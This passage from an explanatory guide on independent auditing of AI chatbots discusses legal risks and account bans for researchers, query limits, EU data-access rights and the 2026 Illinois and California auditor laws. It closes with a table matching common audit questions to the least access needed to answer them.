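Auditors who use ordinary accounts to avoid special treatment may break the company's rules. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, warns that researchers could face legal claims over copyright, breach of contract or getting around terms of service, for example by scraping data.

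Outside auditors can also lose their accounts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that no major developer of general-purpose models fully protected outside evaluators. Researchers could wait for approval from access programs that didn't respond, or proceed without it and risk a ban. The brief covers older systems such as GPT-4 and Midjourney v6, so some companies may have changed their policies since.

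The brief calls for a safe harbor, which is legal protection for research done in good faith. It would not give researchers more access, but they could use the access they have with less fear of legal action. If the company decides what counts as good faith, though, it could deny protection to the auditors it most dislikes.

Limits on the number of queries can make an audit impractical even when it is legal. At the pace Wang and colleagues chose for chat products, an auditor would need 25 days to have a good chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases. A ban could end the audit early, but an auditor who sends the two versions of each pair close together will still have complete pairs to analyze.

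European law gives outsiders some rights to data. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data in certain circumstances. This could help audit a social network's recommendations, but an auditor can't assume that it covers a separate chatbot. Users can also request their own records under the GDPR and donate them to researchers, as in the study by Dash and colleagues. Neither law entitles every researcher to a random sample of a chatbot's conversations.

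### The auditor laws of 2026

Several US states and members of Congress took up AI audits in 2026. In July, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that requires annual independent audits of major developers of the most advanced AI (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), developers must now show that their safety processes work as intended, whereas earlier laws relied on companies' reports about themselves.

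California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors on September 9. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law doesn't require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. These organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards will be relevant evidence, but it won't decide the case.

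The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which the law defines as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A university team's name-swap test seems to fall outside this definition because it examines a chatbot's answers, not the company's internal controls.

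Registered auditors must give the audited company a report that describes any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This rule is useful because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing what the auditor could examine. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

Neither California law gives independent researchers access to AI systems or company data, or protects them from account bans. The Illinois audit requirement covers formal audits of developers, not tests that academics or journalists decide to run themselves. A federal bill introduced on July 23, the FRONTIER Act, would also require audits of leading AI companies.

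The committee's analysis describes a proposal from Anthropic for much more than black-box access. Developers would have to work with an independent evaluator who could use their most capable models, read their full risk reports and ask questions. The evaluator could publish criticism but not confidential details. Only the developer's chosen evaluator would get this access.

More laws seem likely. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Required audits can still achieve little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, says New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Independent researchers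 will still be needed after the new laws take effect, because they can look for harms that required audits leave out.

### How much access to ask for

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as "this chatbot ignores names when it suggests salaries", and decides how much evidence would be enough to reject it. This also helps the auditor decide what access to request. To reject the presumption about names, the auditor needs the chatbot's answers, not its weights. The table gives the least access that could reasonably answer some common questions.

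| Question | Least access needed | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Can the service give this dangerous answer? | Black-box access to the service | How often it does so |
| Does changing the name change the advice in these cases? | Black-box access, with enough cases and repeated runs | Why the model reacts to the name |
| Does the app give the same advice as the API? | Black-box access to both | Which layer causes any difference |
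| Does the company give the auditor special treatment? | Black-box access and the help of ordinary users | Whether it does so for prompts the users didn't send |
| How often do users get the dangerous answer? | A random sample of usage logs, or a count from one that the auditor can check | What users did after reading the answer |
| Did the model, the hidden instructions or a filter cause the failure? | The ability to test each part separately | Why that part behaves as it does |
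| Did the training data cause the bias? | The training data, and ideally a second model trained without the suspect material | Whether other models would learn the same bias |
| Did the company know about the problem? | Internal test results, messages and other documents | Whether the company handed over everything |
| Can anyone rule out this failure completely? | No known form of access is enough for a large language model, though internal access may give stronger evidence than queries alone | Whether an untested input would trigger it |
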